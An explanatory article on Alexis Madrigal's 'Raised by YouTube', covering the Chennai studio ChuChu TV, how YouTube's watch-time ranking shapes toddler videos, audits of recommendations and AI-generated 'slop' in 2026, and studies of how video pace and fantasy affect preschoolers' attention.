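# Alexis Madrigal's "Raised by YouTube": recommendation algorithms and children's video

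## What Madrigal reported, and how the article was received

The Atlantic's *Raised by YouTube* (2018) is a magazine feature by the American journalist Alexis C. Madrigal about the videos that very young children watch on YouTube. Most of it is a portrait of ChuChu TV, an animation studio in Chennai, India, whose nursery-rhyme videos had drawn more than 19 billion views by the time he visited. Madrigal argues that YouTube promotes the children's videos that hold attention because attention is easy to count, unlike benefit to a child, and that the history of television suggests the market alone will not fix this. The article was online by 3 October 2018 and ran in the November print issue. According to CBS News' *How will digital assistants like Alexa or Siri change us?*, that issue's cover story was Judith Shulevitz's piece on talking assistants such as Alexa.

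Madrigal was already a contributing editor at The Atlantic in 2016, according to its masthead. Longform, an archive of recommended magazine writing, also includes his features on how self-driving cars are trained and on the history of capitalism as told through the drinking straw.

Madrigal came to the subject as a parent. His two-year-old could rarely sit through the Netflix shows her older brother watched, but when Madrigal showed her a ChuChu video, he had trouble getting his phone back and wanted to know why. He calls the mass of videos aimed at children her age "Toddler YouTube".

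### How YouTube picks the next video

YouTube's recommendation system is software that chooses which videos to suggest or play next from the site's enormous stock. In a 2017 Atlantic article quoted in NextDraft's *Your Kids Are Remaking Entertainment*, Adrienne LaFrance compared the system to a funnel whose inputs include the user's searches, viewing history, region, gender and age. The system also uses data on how audiences have responded to each video. Madrigal names four of these attention metrics: views, subscribers, watch time (the total minutes that viewers spend on a video) and completion rate (the average share of the video that they watch). He objects that none of them measures a video's effect on its viewers.

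YouTube's terms of service set a minimum age of 13, so a toddler generally watches through an adult's account, and the recommendations are presumably based on what both of them have watched.

### The studio in Chennai

Vinoth Chandar, ChuChu's chief executive, had made YouTube videos as a hobby, including Hindu devotionals and clips of his father, a well-known music producer. After he and his wife had a daughter, nicknamed Chu Chu, he used the animation program Flash to make a cartoon of a girl dancing to "Chubby Cheeks", a rhyme popular in India. His daughter wanted to watch it again and again. He uploaded the video to a new channel, where it got 300,000 views within a few weeks. After a second video, based on "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the channel had 5,000 subscribers. As Chandar remembers it, someone at YouTube then got in touch to praise the work, and he and several friends built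 a company from what remained of their IT business. They hired a few animators and released one video a month. Five years later, the company said it employed about 200 people.

By 2018, Madrigal reports, ChuChu's videos had 19 billion views, compared with a little over 5 billion for *Sesame Street*, the American public-television programme for preschoolers. ChuChu's main channel had 19 million subscribers to *Sesame Street*'s 4 million, and its other channels had another 10 million. These figures compare the two producers only on YouTube and leave out everyone who has watched *Sesame Street* on television over five decades. Tubefilter (2018), a trade site that covered the studio the same month, gave a matching total of roughly 30 million subscribers across ten channels. Some of the other figures come from ChuChu itself, including its claims to gain about 40,000 subscribers a day and to draw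 about a third of its views from the United States and India together. CreatorDB's *ChuChu TV* put the studio's YouTube subscribers at 98.2 million on 1 December 2026, about five times the main channel's total in 2018.

B. M. Krishnan, a co-founder and former accountant who became the chief creative officer, begins each video by taking a nursery rhyme and rewriting it if he feels that it ends badly or teaches a poor lesson. In his "Jack and Jill", the children fall down, learn resilience from birds and ants, then fetch the water and give it to their mother. Chandar sets the new words to music. Krishnan then plans the sequence of shots, and the two sometimes demonstrate dance moves from Telugu-language cinema for the animators. Chandar credits the rewriting with part of the studio's worldwide success.

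Neither man had trained in teaching or child development, and they relied on what had worked at home. Krishnan had taught his children left and right in the car, where everyone faced the same way, so ChuChu's video on the subject shows its characters from behind to make their left the viewer's left. That seems a sensible way to teach it. The founders also believe that every shot should contain several things for a child to notice, such as a bird flying past in the background. But Colleen Russo Johnson, the children's-media scholar whom Madrigal consulted, thought so much movement was likely to distract from learning.

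Once a video is posted, YouTube shows the studio a graph of how many viewers are still watching at each point. A completion rate of 60 percent marks a hit, which for a three-minute song means an average viewing time of one minute and 48 seconds. Madrigal writes that ChuChu and companies like it can see exactly what holds a toddler's attention, moment by moment. This slightly overstates what the graph can show, because it records when playback stops but not whether the child lost interest or a parent took the phone back.

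Americans often tell Chandar that he must have cracked the algorithm, but he calls the idea "a complete myth". Madrigal mostly agrees with him. Every video maker gets some version of the same graphs, ChuChu's titles are plain while cheaper channels stuff theirs with search terms, and Chandar says he uses the data to tune his own and his colleagues' sense of what works. Even without cracking the algorithm, though, a studio that keeps adjusting its videos until fewer viewers leave will end up with videos that do well on the metrics YouTube ranks by.

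Madrigal writes that parents also changed the product. As adults came to use YouTube to occupy a child on a trip or through a meal, they looked for longer videos, and the most popular format shifted from the three-minute song to the compilation of 30 to 45 minutes or more. Compilations can also get more watch time than songs, even when viewers leave early. If the average viewer watches only a fifth of a 45-minute compilation, that is still nine minutes, five times what the three-minute hit gets. ChuChu's most popular video by far, with 1.5 billion views, is a compilation that opens with "Johny Johny Yes Papa", in which a father catches his small son eating sugar at night, the boy denies it, and the family's children all end up dancing.

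ChuChu made other changes after parents complained. When parents questioned its all-light-skinned cast, it switched to two light-skinned and two dark-skinned leads. It also removed toy guns that they had objected to in one video. Parents wondered about an earlier "Johny Johny" in which the boy shares a bed with his family, as is common in India, so in the new version he has his own room.

None of this much resembles the violent or half-automated children's videos that the artist James Bridle described in a 2017 essay, which Madrigal covers in about a paragraph. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) compared channels hosting disturbing videos aimed at children with channels that post only suitable ones. It lists ChuChu among the most popular Indian channels in the suitable group. "Suitable" here means only that the videos are not disturbing, and they may or may not teach a child anything.

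### What happened to television

Madrigal judges ChuChu against what children watched before. In hours of viewing, the change looks harmless. The average American household had the television on for four hours and 35 minutes a day in 1949–50, and the figure rose to eight hours and 55 minutes in 2009–10 before it began to fall. If phones are now taking some of that time, he sees little reason to prefer television as a medium, but he values the work that people put into children's television over those decades.

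Madrigal's account starts with early children's television, which was bad and scarce. It consisted of cartoons, cowboy shows and cheap local programmes, and children often watched whatever was on for adults. One teacher in the early 1950s complained that pupils whose families had bought a television could no longer finish a task. Congress held hearings in 1952, 1954 and 1955, but little came of them. Madrigal cites the media scholar Keisha Hoerrner's description of the pattern, in which the government scolded the industry, the industry promised to improve, and the government then left it alone.

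The improvement came in the late 1960s, from campaigners and from programmes backed by public and charitable money. Action for Children's Television pressed for specific changes to children's programmes, and public money funded the new Corporation for Public Broadcasting. The Children's Television Workshop, funded by the Ford Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the federal government, brought education experts together with the puppeteer Jim Henson to make *Sesame Street*. The forerunner of the public network PBS began to distribute *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*. Commercial cable channels later adopted the methods of these programmes in shows such as *Blue's Clues* and *Dora the Explorer*. This last step matters most for a company like ChuChu, because it suggests that a business can adopt good methods once somebody else has paid to develop them.

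Madrigal cites several studies as evidence that the effort helped children. In one, *Sesame Street* improved children's vocabulary whatever their parents' education or attitudes. In another, regular adult television held back vocabulary, while high-quality educational programmes sped up language learning. He spends longest on a 1980s project in which a team from the University of Massachusetts at Amherst placed cameras in over 100 homes. Those households and hundreds of others also wrote down what they watched. More than a decade later, children who had watched educational programmes as preschoolers had higher grades, read more books and showed less aggression. Watching violent programmes was associated with lower grades, particularly among girls. The team concluded that what children watched mattered much more than how much they watched.

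This is an association, and Madrigal says little about the possibility that parents who chose educational programmes also helped their children in other ways. The *Sesame Street* vocabulary result partly addresses this concern, because it held across differences in parents' education and attitudes. Still, the history is better evidence that good children's television is possible than it is for any exact estimate of its effects.

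The history of *Sesame Street* may not fully carry over to YouTube. Public television stations broadcast the show to children across America, but a better toddler video on YouTube has to compete for a place in searches and suggestions. Madrigal reports that ChuChu's own newer, slower videos were struggling to displace its old ones there.

Even so, he came away from Chennai feeling "okay" about where children's media was heading. American companies had dominated the field, and now the popular studios were in London, Moscow, Bangalore, Dubai, Tel Aviv and a Romanian town near the Moldovan border. In ChuChu's videos children of every skin tone sing English nursery rhymes in Indian accents, perform Indian dances and keep company with a creature that is half unicorn and half elephant. Madrigal reads these hybrids as cosmopolitan: they take for granted that all children belong to one community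 with a common stock of stories. (The change to Johny's bedroom pulls the other way, since there the studio dropped an Indian custom that some parents found strange.)

Madrigal offers Fred Rogers as the model to follow. Rogers had no deep academic background in child development either, and he spent the 15 years between his first children's show and the national premiere of *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood* making his work better for children. ChuChu, at five years old, had already slowed its pacing, started a teaching series called *Learning English Is Fun* and helped to develop a preschool app. But it did not regularly work with academics and had not tried to use what earlier makers of educational television had learned, so the comparison is more a hope for the studio's next ten years than a description of its work so far. Madrigal also proposes changes at YouTube, chiefly that it move families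 to YouTube Kids, its separate app for children. The article ends with Krishnan retelling a parable about generosity from the *Mahābhārata*, a Sanskrit epic, in which a prince gives away two mountains of gold. Krishnan plans to adapt the parable into a ChuChu story that includes pizza.

### Reception

The article drew recommendations but little argument. NextDraft's *You(Test)Tube Babies* recommended it on 3 October 2018, and Longform selected it on 8 October. ArtsJournal, a digest of arts news, ran two items on it. *Inside The Capital Of Toddler YouTube (Oh Yes, It’s A Thing)* gave the ChuChu and *Sesame Street* figures and mentioned the scholar's reservations. *How Children’s TV Has Become Globalized* only reprinted the passage in which Madrigal calls Toddler YouTube both "a trash fire" and "an explosion of creativity". NextDraft quoted the same passage and added that video makers were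 coming for children's attention spans. Neither extract mentioned Krishnan's rewritten rhymes or Chandar's daughter.

The fullest response came from Amid Amidi, editor in chief of the animation news site Cartoon Brew, who called the article essential reading for anyone who works in children's animation. Amidi shared Madrigal's pleasure that small foreign companies were breaking the hold of the American ones, but he thought far less of their videos than Madrigal did, describing them as mostly lacking in creative integrity and educational value. He was harsher about Google, YouTube's owner, which he said has no regard for children's welfare and pretends that under-13s don't watch YouTube so that it can keep profiting from an unplanned experiment on them. Madrigal had also written that YouTube was hiding behind its terms of service, but he went on to call YouTube Kids "very good" and printed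 replies from a YouTube executive. Nothing in his reporting establishes the motive Amidi attributed to Google. Amidi also offered no evidence beyond the article for his claim that nobody was researching whether YouTube's unregulated videos benefit children.

No letters to The Atlantic about the article, interviews with Madrigal about it, or confirmed scholarly citations of it have been found. ChuChu TV does not seem to have responded to it publicly. The studio's list of its press coverage, *Press*, includes articles from that autumn in *Forbes India*, Kidscreen and Tubefilter, but not Madrigal's.

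## Does ranking by attention favour the wrong children's videos?

Madrigal complains that YouTube ranks children's videos by attention because it can't easily measure anything better. In The Atlantic, he quotes the historian Theodore Porter on the appeal of numbers: "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." His evidence is ChuChu's catalogue, in which slower, more educational videos were struggling to displace older, busier ones.

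ChuChu's busy videos are also its older ones, so this example doesn't show whether they have more attention because they are busy or because they are old. Madrigal says the newer videos had not had time to build up as much. If age is the explanation, a slow old video would have the same advantage over a busy new one, and the problem would be the head start that any established video has. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing slow and busy videos posted at about the same time, which Madrigal doesn't do.

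Chandar's explanation is simpler. He thinks good videos win because children like them. Some evidence supports him. If stuffing titles with search terms were the main cause of success, the channels that do it should have been the most successful, but Madrigal reports that none of their videos had reached ChuChu's scale. *The Algorithm That Makes Preschoolers Obsessed With YouTube*, an article reposted on downes.ca, takes a similar view, calling the YouTube app "a giant reflection of what kids want". But this argument assumes that watch time is a fair measure of liking. Watch time doesn't distinguish a delighted toddler from one who can't look away, and either may still be watching only because an adult is cooking dinner.

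Bridle (2017), in *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, was more interested in how the videos come to be made. Bridle counted at least 17 million versions of the "Finger Family" song on YouTube. When a theme like this catches on, producers copy it and fill their titles with popular search terms so that their versions appear in searches and play next. One channel with human actors was making Finger Family songs about Halloween, farm animals, safari animals and Batman, and its performers seemed to Bridle to be imitating a machine. Other channels used no actors and recombined stock animations and soundtracks. The knock-offs of familiar characters were worse. A cartoon in which Peppa Pig's trip to the dentist turns into torture appeared on the first page of results for "peppa pig dentist".

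In the second half of the essay, which the Daily Dot republished, a friend of Bridle's who works in digital video describes the likely business behind such videos, in which perhaps half a dozen people turn out cheap animation in bulk for the advertising money, and longer videos apparently earn more. Bridle concludes that "the system is complicit in the abuse". The essay gives good evidence of what was there, but little of how often children saw it. One of the channels it examines had 170 subscribers, and Bridle warns that bots supplied an unknown share of the views.

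### What a watch-time score rewards

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, is still the fullest public account of how YouTube turned attention into a ranking. The system it describes had two stages. One neural network picked a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, largely based on what the viewer had watched and searched for. A second network scored each candidate, and the viewer saw the highest scorers. The score was roughly the expected watch time per showing, which is the chance that the viewer would click on the video multiplied by the minutes they would then watch. The engineers preferred this to counting clicks, which rewards misleading titles on videos that people soon abandon.

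An invented example shows what this does to children's videos. Suppose that YouTube can suggest either a song or a compilation, with these figures:

| | 3-minute song | 40-minute compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Showings that lead to a click | 10% | 8% |
| Average minutes watched after a click | 2.4 | 18 |
| Completion rate | 80% | 45% |
| Expected watch time per showing | 0.24 minutes | 1.44 minutes |

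The song gets more clicks, and most of its viewers nearly finish it, yet the compilation scores six times as high. Improving the song would hardly help, because even if everyone who clicked watched all three minutes, it would need a click on 48 percent of its showings to match the compilation's score. A studio with several hit songs therefore has good reason to combine them into one long video, even if no parent asks for longer videos.

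The score doesn't measure learning, so neither video's score would change if the song taught every child a new word and the compilation taught nobody anything. It also doesn't favour bad videos as such, since a 40-minute episode of *Sesame Street* that held its audience equally well would get the same 1.44.

The model estimates average watch time per showing directly instead of multiplying the two quantities. The engineers trained it on past showings, weighting each clicked showing by the time watched and each unclicked one as 1. The odds it learns therefore equal total watch time divided by the number of unclicked showings. Over 1,000 showings, that is 240 minutes divided by 900, or 0.27, for the song and 1,440 divided by 920, or 1.57, for the compilation. Both are slightly above the true averages, but the error is small as long as most showings go unclicked.

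The 2016 paper also complicates the story of ChuChu's old videos. YouTube's engineers knew that a model trained on past behaviour tends to favour older uploads, so they gave it the age of each training example to correct for this. Outsiders can't tell how well the correction works for nursery rhymes, which families may replay for years.

YouTube has since disclosed other signals. In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), Zhe Zhao and colleagues at Google described a ranking model that predicts likes and dismissals as well as clicks and watch time, then combines the predictions using weights that engineers tune by hand. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president, listed clicks, watch time, survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes in a 2021 post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System*. The surveys ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and YouTube treats time spent on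 videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". (Its quality principles for children's videos date from the same year.)

These additions answer some of Madrigal's criticism for adult viewers. They help less with Toddler YouTube, because a two-year-old can't fill in a survey. Any answer would come from a parent, who may rate a video well because it kept the child quiet for 20 minutes.

### Where the recommendations lead

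Researchers outside YouTube can't see the scores, so they follow the recommendations and record which videos they lead to. Smith, Toor and van Kessel (2018), in *Many Turn to YouTube for Children's Content, News, How-To Lessons*, did this for the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. Their program picked one of 14,509 popular English-language channels at random and took one of its top five videos. It then picked one of that video's top five recommendations at random, and repeated this step until it had four recommended videos. It completed 174,117 of these walks over six weeks in the summer of 2018.

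The videos got longer and more popular as each walk went on. The starting videos averaged nine minutes and 31 seconds, the first recommendations averaged nearly three minutes more, and the last averaged nearly 15 minutes. Average views rose from about 8 million for the starting videos to nearly 30 million after one step and over 40 million by the end. The pattern held even when a walk began with one of a channel's latest uploads.

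After his feature, Madrigal wrote about the study in *How YouTube's Algorithm Really Works*. The growth in length is what ranking by watch time would produce, and the growth in popularity fits his account of old hits that newer videos can't displace. But the study only partly supports him. The automated walks followed the recommendations YouTube gives an anonymous viewer, whereas a toddler usually gets recommendations shaped by a parent's viewing history. Random clicking also tends to lead to videos that many other videos link to, and those would probably be popular even if YouTube ranked by educational value. Smith and colleagues also didn't rate the videos for quality.

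Of the 50 most-recommended videos in the study, 11 were for small children. The top video, recommended 615 times, was a nursery-rhyme compilation from Cocomelon, a rival of ChuChu's. Two more Cocomelon videos made the list, which fits Chandar's view that popular, professionally made songs rise in the rankings. But the list also included "Learn Colors with Spiderman 3D w Trucks Cars Surprise Toys Play Doh for Children", recommended 393 times. Its makers later changed the title to include King Kong, which is the behaviour Bridle described.

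Another of the 11, a compilation of the cartoon *Oddbods*, is evidence against the idea that newcomers can't attract a large audience. It had about 34,000 views when the program first reached it and nearly 30 million by the last time. Smith and colleagues could not say whether the recommendations caused the increase.

None of this shows how often a child meets the disturbing videos that worried Bridle. Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) tried to measure that in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*. Two of the researchers and 76 students labelled nearly 4,800 videos, and the team used the labels to train a classifier that uses a video's title, tags, thumbnail and statistics. The classifier separated appropriate from inappropriate videos with 84.3 percent accuracy. To simulate a toddler's browsing, the team then used a program that searched for a children's term, opened one of the top ten results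 at random and followed random recommendations for ten steps. It repeated this 100 times for each term.

In the paper's latest version, 3.5 percent of walks reached at least one inappropriate video when the search terms came from "Elsagate" videos, compared with 1.3 percent for other children's search terms. "Elsagate" is the press's name for videos that put characters such as Elsa and Spider-Man into violent or sexual scenes. The researchers removed any offensive words from the Elsagate terms before using them. Papadamou and colleagues write that young children are "likely" to encounter inappropriate videos, which is too strong for a single session. If sessions were independent, an encounter would become more likely than not after about 20 sessions at the higher rate.

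Both rates may well be too low, though. The researchers looked at all 338 videos that the classifier had flagged during the walks and judged 84.6 percent of them, or about 286, disturbing. They also sampled 300 of the 176,619 videos it had passed as appropriate and found that 1.6 percent were disturbing. At that rate, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, around ten times as many as it caught. This estimate is very rough because it rests on about five videos. The researchers also defined "disturbing" broadly, as anything aimed at children aged one to five that goes beyond the mildest American film rating. That includes sexual material and child abuse, but also scary sound effects and injections.

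Bridle was right that these videos appeared close to ordinary children's videos and borrowed their titles and tags. By May 2019, only a fifth of the videos the team had labelled disturbing were offline, although the average one had been up for more than two and a half years.

The study gives less support to the idea that YouTube leads children progressively towards inappropriate videos. Most of the inappropriate videos appeared at the beginning of a walk. Of the walks that began with Peppa Pig searches, 2.9 percent included an inappropriate video at some point, and 2.3 percent included one by the first step. In the larger set of Elsagate-related videos, about 97 percent of the recommendations from inappropriate videos were for appropriate ones. Among the videos the team labelled from that set, suitable ones also had far more views than disturbing ones, which is some evidence for Chandar's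 position.

### AI-generated videos

In 2017 Bridle could only guess how much of a video a machine had made, but by 2026 anyone could generate a whole one. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, asks parents of toddlers for links to the YouTube videos their children have watched, so that her lab can rate them for quality. At a July webinar, the Brookings Institution's *Behind the Screen* (2026), she said that some of the videos had become nonsensical, and showed examples of AI slop, cheap AI-generated videos made in bulk to catch attention. In one, an ice-cream cone turns into a baby animal, its pregnant mother looks on, and something explodes.

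Lajka's *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, the main investigation, published in The New York Times in February 2026, describes a review of more than 1,000 videos that YouTube had recommended to young children. Over several weeks, reporters opened videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon, *Bluey* and Ms. Rachel in a private browser, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, for 15 minutes at a time. They checked the Shorts by hand for YouTube's AI labels and for visual errors, and used detection software. In one session, after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40 percent of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated images. Many of the AI videos they found had millions of views, and none was much longer than 30 seconds. Lajka later said, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that she had expected to see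 more Shorts like *Bluey* after watching it, but hadn't really.

The 40 percent figure has been applied too broadly. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, an American group that campaigns on children's media, told the Brookings audience that 40 percent of the recommendations following shows like Cocomelon contained AI content, but the figure comes from one 15-minute session of Shorts after one video. In a separate test reported by Search Engine Journal, the video-editing company Kapwing classed 104 (21 percent) of the first 500 Shorts shown to a new account as AI slop, though the account was not set up to resemble a child's.

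Neither test shows that the ranking favours AI videos, because neither compares the feed with all the videos available. If four in ten of the Shorts made for toddlers were AI-generated, choosing among them at random would give the Times's result. The supply is very large. LA School Report found that one channel, Jo Jo Funland, had posted over 10,000 videos in seven months, while *Sesame Street* had posted about 3,900 in 20 years. When Kapwing repeated its test on TikTok, 294 of 500 videos were slop, so a high share of slop isn't unique to YouTube's ranking.

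Even so, the AI videos are the best evidence yet for Bridle's account of production. Radesky described YouTubers who teach others to mass-produce these videos in the hope that one will catch on. Because each video costs almost nothing to make, a producer can try thousands of combinations and let the recommendation system find the few that hold a child's attention. The AI videos also support Madrigal's complaint that attention metrics don't measure quality. Radesky argued that the AI videos crowd better work out of the feed and take views from the people who made it, though she gave no figures for the loss.

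By Chandar's test, a nonsensical alphabet video with millions of views has won because children liked it, which is awkward for him. One maker of such videos, Syeda Jaria Hassan, taught at a Montessori school in Pakistan before AI videos became her full-time job. She defends hers in terms that Chandar might recognise, telling the Times that children's television has always relied on visual effects. David Lowenstein, formerly of PBS Kids, said at the Brookings event that the important difference is whether someone designed a video around child development, whatever tools they used. Much of the hand-made animation on YouTube would also fail that standard.

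A better audit would imitate particular viewers and compare what each is recommended. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) does this in Kyrgyzstan with "sock puppets", programs that pose as users with different characteristics and record YouTube's recommendations. Its researchers are studying whether YouTube steers Kyrgyz children towards non-Indigenous content, which is a question about culture rather than AI or educational value. Researchers could test Madrigal's argument with the same method by rating the quality of the recommended videos and comparing them with videos the system did not recommend.

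YouTube responded to the Times by acting on individual cases. It cut off advertising income for the five channels the paper had sent as examples and blocked them from YouTube Kids. It also took three realistic AI videos off that app and deleted another video for breaking its child-safety rules. A spokesperson said creators must disclose realistic AI content, but the rule doesn't cover animation, which is what most toddlers watch. In April, according to Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026), Fairplay sent YouTube and Google an open letter of protest signed by 135 organisations and individual experts.

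YouTube took broader measures that summer. Constantin (2026) reported in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that it had closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views by mid-June. Some people who make their own videos without showing their faces complained that the crackdown was hurting them too. Pal (2026) reported in *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps* that YouTube tightened its payment rules against "inauthentic content" in July but did not ban AI. McClure (2026) explained in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* that in August YouTube still allowed AI-generated videos if they followed set rules.

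Withholding payment gives producers less reason to make these videos, but it doesn't by itself change how the system ranks existing ones. Franz said in July that parents still had no setting to filter out AI videos, even on YouTube Kids. Constantin says that in June YouTube was testing surveys that ask viewers to identify AI slop, which is the measure closest to the ranking problem. For toddlers' videos, the surveys would depend on an adult having watched.

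## Do fast, busy videos hinder young children's learning?

Madrigal asked Colleen Russo Johnson, who co-directs UCLA's Center for Scholars & Storytellers and advises children's studios, to watch "Johny Johny Yes Papa" and a few other ChuChu videos. In one of them, a boy performs "Head, Shoulders, Knees, and Toes" between two dancing cows while a crowd waves, stars spin and the floor lights up. Johnson saw "bright lights, extraneous elements, and faster pacing." She told The Atlantic that young children learn best from a video that unfolds slowly, the way an adult reads them a book, because it lets them look at whatever the song is about. A child watching the cows may miss the body parts the song names. She also worried that children who get used to constant movement may come to need it to pay attention.

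These claims are separate, because a busy video could teach badly without doing lasting harm, and a child could get hooked on busy videos that taught well. Researchers don't seem to have tested either claim on ChuChu's videos, and the closest experiments support Johnson less than they first seemed to.

Krishnan and Chandar mostly wanted to make wholesome entertainment, perhaps with some moral instruction, and they use movement to hold a child's interest. That approach has some merit, since a child who has stopped watching can't learn from a video.

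Psychologists disagree about why children keep watching, and Kostyrka-Allchorne, Cooper and Simpson describe two theories in *Disentangling the effects of video pace and story realism on children’s attention*. Singer argued in 1980 that children are passive viewers whose attention returns to the screen whenever something changes, and that long exposure to fast television makes them depend on such changes. Anderson and Lorch replied in 1983 that children look at what they can understand. ChuChu's viewing graphs can't show which theory is right.

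### What young children learn from a screen

Children under two learn little from most videos, whether slow or fast. Researchers call this the video deficit. A team that included Georgene Troseth, Johnson's doctoral adviser, showed that toddlers struggle to connect what they see on a flat screen with the three-dimensional world. Madrigal says this is why the Baby Einstein videos failed as teaching tools. Children that age gain far more from people and real surroundings.

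The deficit has exceptions. Gath, Swit and colleagues, in *Educational content features of screen media for preschoolers*, cite two studies in which toddlers could learn from a video how to order objects by size if they already knew the character, but were unlikely to if they didn't. They also describe a study by Linebarger and Walker, who tracked what children watched from six to 30 months of age. Those who watched *Blue's Clues* and *Dora the Explorer* had larger vocabularies at the end, while those who watched *Barney & Friends* and *Teletubbies* had smaller ones. *Blue's Clues* and *Dora* name objects, speak directly to children and give them chances to answer.

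Evidence for learning is stronger among older preschoolers, especially those from poorer families. *Television and Children's Executive Function* (Lillard, Li and Boguszewski, 2015) reports that low-income children who watched *Sesame Street* were better prepared for school than those who did not. Wright and colleagues followed children from low- and moderate-income families for three years. Those who watched more educational programmes at ages two and three had better letter, number and vocabulary scores at five.

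In the University of Massachusetts study that Madrigal relies on, this pattern continues into adolescence. Teenagers who had watched educational programmes as preschoolers had better grades, were more creative and placed more value on achievement. But the researchers did not assign programmes at random, so a child's own curiosity could explain the link as easily as helpful parents could. A curious four-year-old may ask for educational programmes and later do well at school. The findings Madrigal reports also compare kinds of programme, not speeds, so they provide little evidence about pacing.

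Gath and colleagues published a larger study of the same type in August 2026. They used data on 5,338 New Zealand children whose mothers had named the programmes the children watched most at age two, and looked at the children's skills at four and a half. Watching more television went with better counting among children whose programmes contained a lot of maths teaching, and with worse counting among those whose programmes contained little. Language teaching went with better vocabulary and communication only in the most deprived areas, and literacy teaching made no difference anywhere. These are still associations, but they suggest that it matters whether a programme contains any teaching.

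### Pace or fantasy?

Experiments can test cause more directly, because researchers decide who watches what. *The Immediate Impact of Different Types of Television* (Lillard and Peterson, 2011) reported a widely publicised experiment with 60 four-year-olds. The researchers randomly assigned 20 to watch nine minutes of *SpongeBob SquarePants*, 20 to watch nine minutes of *Caillou*, a gentle cartoon about an ordinary boy, and 20 to draw. The scene changed completely every 11 seconds in *SpongeBob* and every 34 seconds in *Caillou*.

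They then tested the children's executive function, the mental skills people use to control their attention and behaviour. Each child had to move two disks between pegs according to rules, repeat numbers backwards, and touch their toes when told to touch their head. Each also waited alone with a snack, knowing they would get a bigger one if they held off eating it.

The *SpongeBob* group waited an average of 146 seconds, the *Caillou* group 257 and the drawing group 242. Three children in the *SpongeBob* group solved the disk puzzle, compared with seven in the *Caillou* group and 14 in the drawing group. The groups hardly differed at repeating numbers. When Lillard and Peterson combined the three tasks other than waiting, the preceding activity explained about 15 percent of the variation in scores after allowing for age. That is a large effect for nine minutes of cartoon, but the difference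 between the two cartoons on this combined score was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

*SpongeBob* is faster than *Caillou*, but it is also full of impossible events, and its makers intended it for children of six and over. *Further Examination of the Immediate Impact of Television on Children's Executive Function* (Lillard, Drell and colleagues, 2015) therefore tried to separate pace from fantasy. Each of 80 four-year-olds watched one of four cartoons: *SpongeBob* (fast and fantastical), *Little Einsteins* (slow and fantastical), *Phineas and Ferb* (fast and realistic) or *Little Bill* (slow and realistic). Children did worse after the two fantastical cartoons, and pace made no significant difference. The published statistics imply that fantasy explained about 6 percent of the remaining variation, less than half the 2011 figure. But the study used only one cartoon of each type, so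 some other feature of those shows could be responsible.

A cleaner method is to keep the content the same and change only the speed. Namazi and Sadeghi (2024), in *The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention*, reviewed 15 papers covering 1,855 children aged two to seven. In five of the experiments, the fast and slow videos had the same or similar content:

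| Video and year | Children | Result after the faster version |
|---|---|---|
| *Sesame Street* segments, 40 minutes (1977) | 72, aged 4 | No difference in persistence or impulsiveness |
| Filmed story, 3.5 minutes (2009) | 37, aged 4 to 7 | Fewer errors overall; 4-year-olds were worse at shifting attention, 6-year-olds better |
| Filmed story, 4 minutes (2017) | 70, aged 2 to 4½ | Switched between toys more often |
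| Filmed stories, 5 to 6 minutes (2019) | 187, aged 3½ to 5 | Faster responses, but only after a realistic story |
| *Postman Pat*, 15 minutes (2022) | 41, aged 3 and 4 | No difference in problem-solving |

The 1977 experiment is the closest to Johnson's complaint, because its researchers counted movement, lively music and excited talking, as well as camera cuts, as part of pace. But even its fast version was slow by later standards. *Sesame Street* doubled its rate of cuts between 1980 and 2000 and was still among the slowest children's programmes on air, according to Lillard and colleagues.

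The toy-switching result is the best evidence here that pace affects toddlers. But it comes from one experiment with a four-minute video, and switching toys quickly isn't obviously bad for a two-year-old.

Ashley Hinten, Damian Scarf and Kana Imuta have since combined the experiments statistically. Dolan (2025), in *Fantastical content, not editing speed, depletes children’s cognitive resources*, reports that they found no significant overall effect of pace in 19 studies of 1,431 children aged 18 months to ten years. But pace had a more negative effect on attention and impulse control than on planning and problem-solving, so Johnson's concern about distraction may be partly justified. In 16 studies of 1,297 children up to the age of six, those who had watched fantastical programmes did worse on tests afterwards.

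The fantasy result is also uncertain. Hinten told Dolan that the difference was "not especially large" and that some experiments had found the opposite. In one of these, Kostyrka-Allchorne and colleagues filmed the same narrator reading either a realistic story about a library or a story about a witch and talking animals. Children who heard the witch story became better at holding back an automatic response, whatever the pace. Hinten's 2021 doctoral thesis, *The short- and long-term effects of television pace and fantasy rates*, included two earlier meta-analyses and concluded that the effects of both pace and fantasy were weak and non-significant.

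Only a few of these experiments included toddlers. Essex, Bedford and colleagues (2025), in *Toddlers Viewing Fantastical Cartoons*, tested 36 children aged 18 months. Each visited the laboratory twice and watched about seven minutes of *Looney Tunes* clips, once with impossible events, such as Daffy Duck multiplying into several ducks, and once without. The two sets of clips had similar amounts of flicker and numbers of cuts. Between clips, a black circle flashed on one side of a screen, and about a second later a target appeared on the other side. Looking at the target brought up a cartoon animal, so the toddlers had to learn to ignore the flash and look the other way.

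Before the cartoons, the toddlers succeeded in about three trials out of ten. By the last round, their success rate had risen by 45 percentage points with the realistic clips and 28 points with the impossible ones. The difference in improvement was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and only about 25 toddlers contributed usable data to that round. Their eyes moved around the screen in much the same way during both sets of clips, so Essex and colleagues suspect that toddlers tire because impossible events are hard to make sense of. Johnson instead thought that extra movement pulls a child's eyes away from what matters.

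### How far this applies to ChuChu

None of the 15 papers that Namazi and Sadeghi reviewed used a ChuChu video or anything from a similar nursery-rhyme channel. The children averaged nearly five years old, and most watched for under 25 minutes, which is shorter than a typical compilation.

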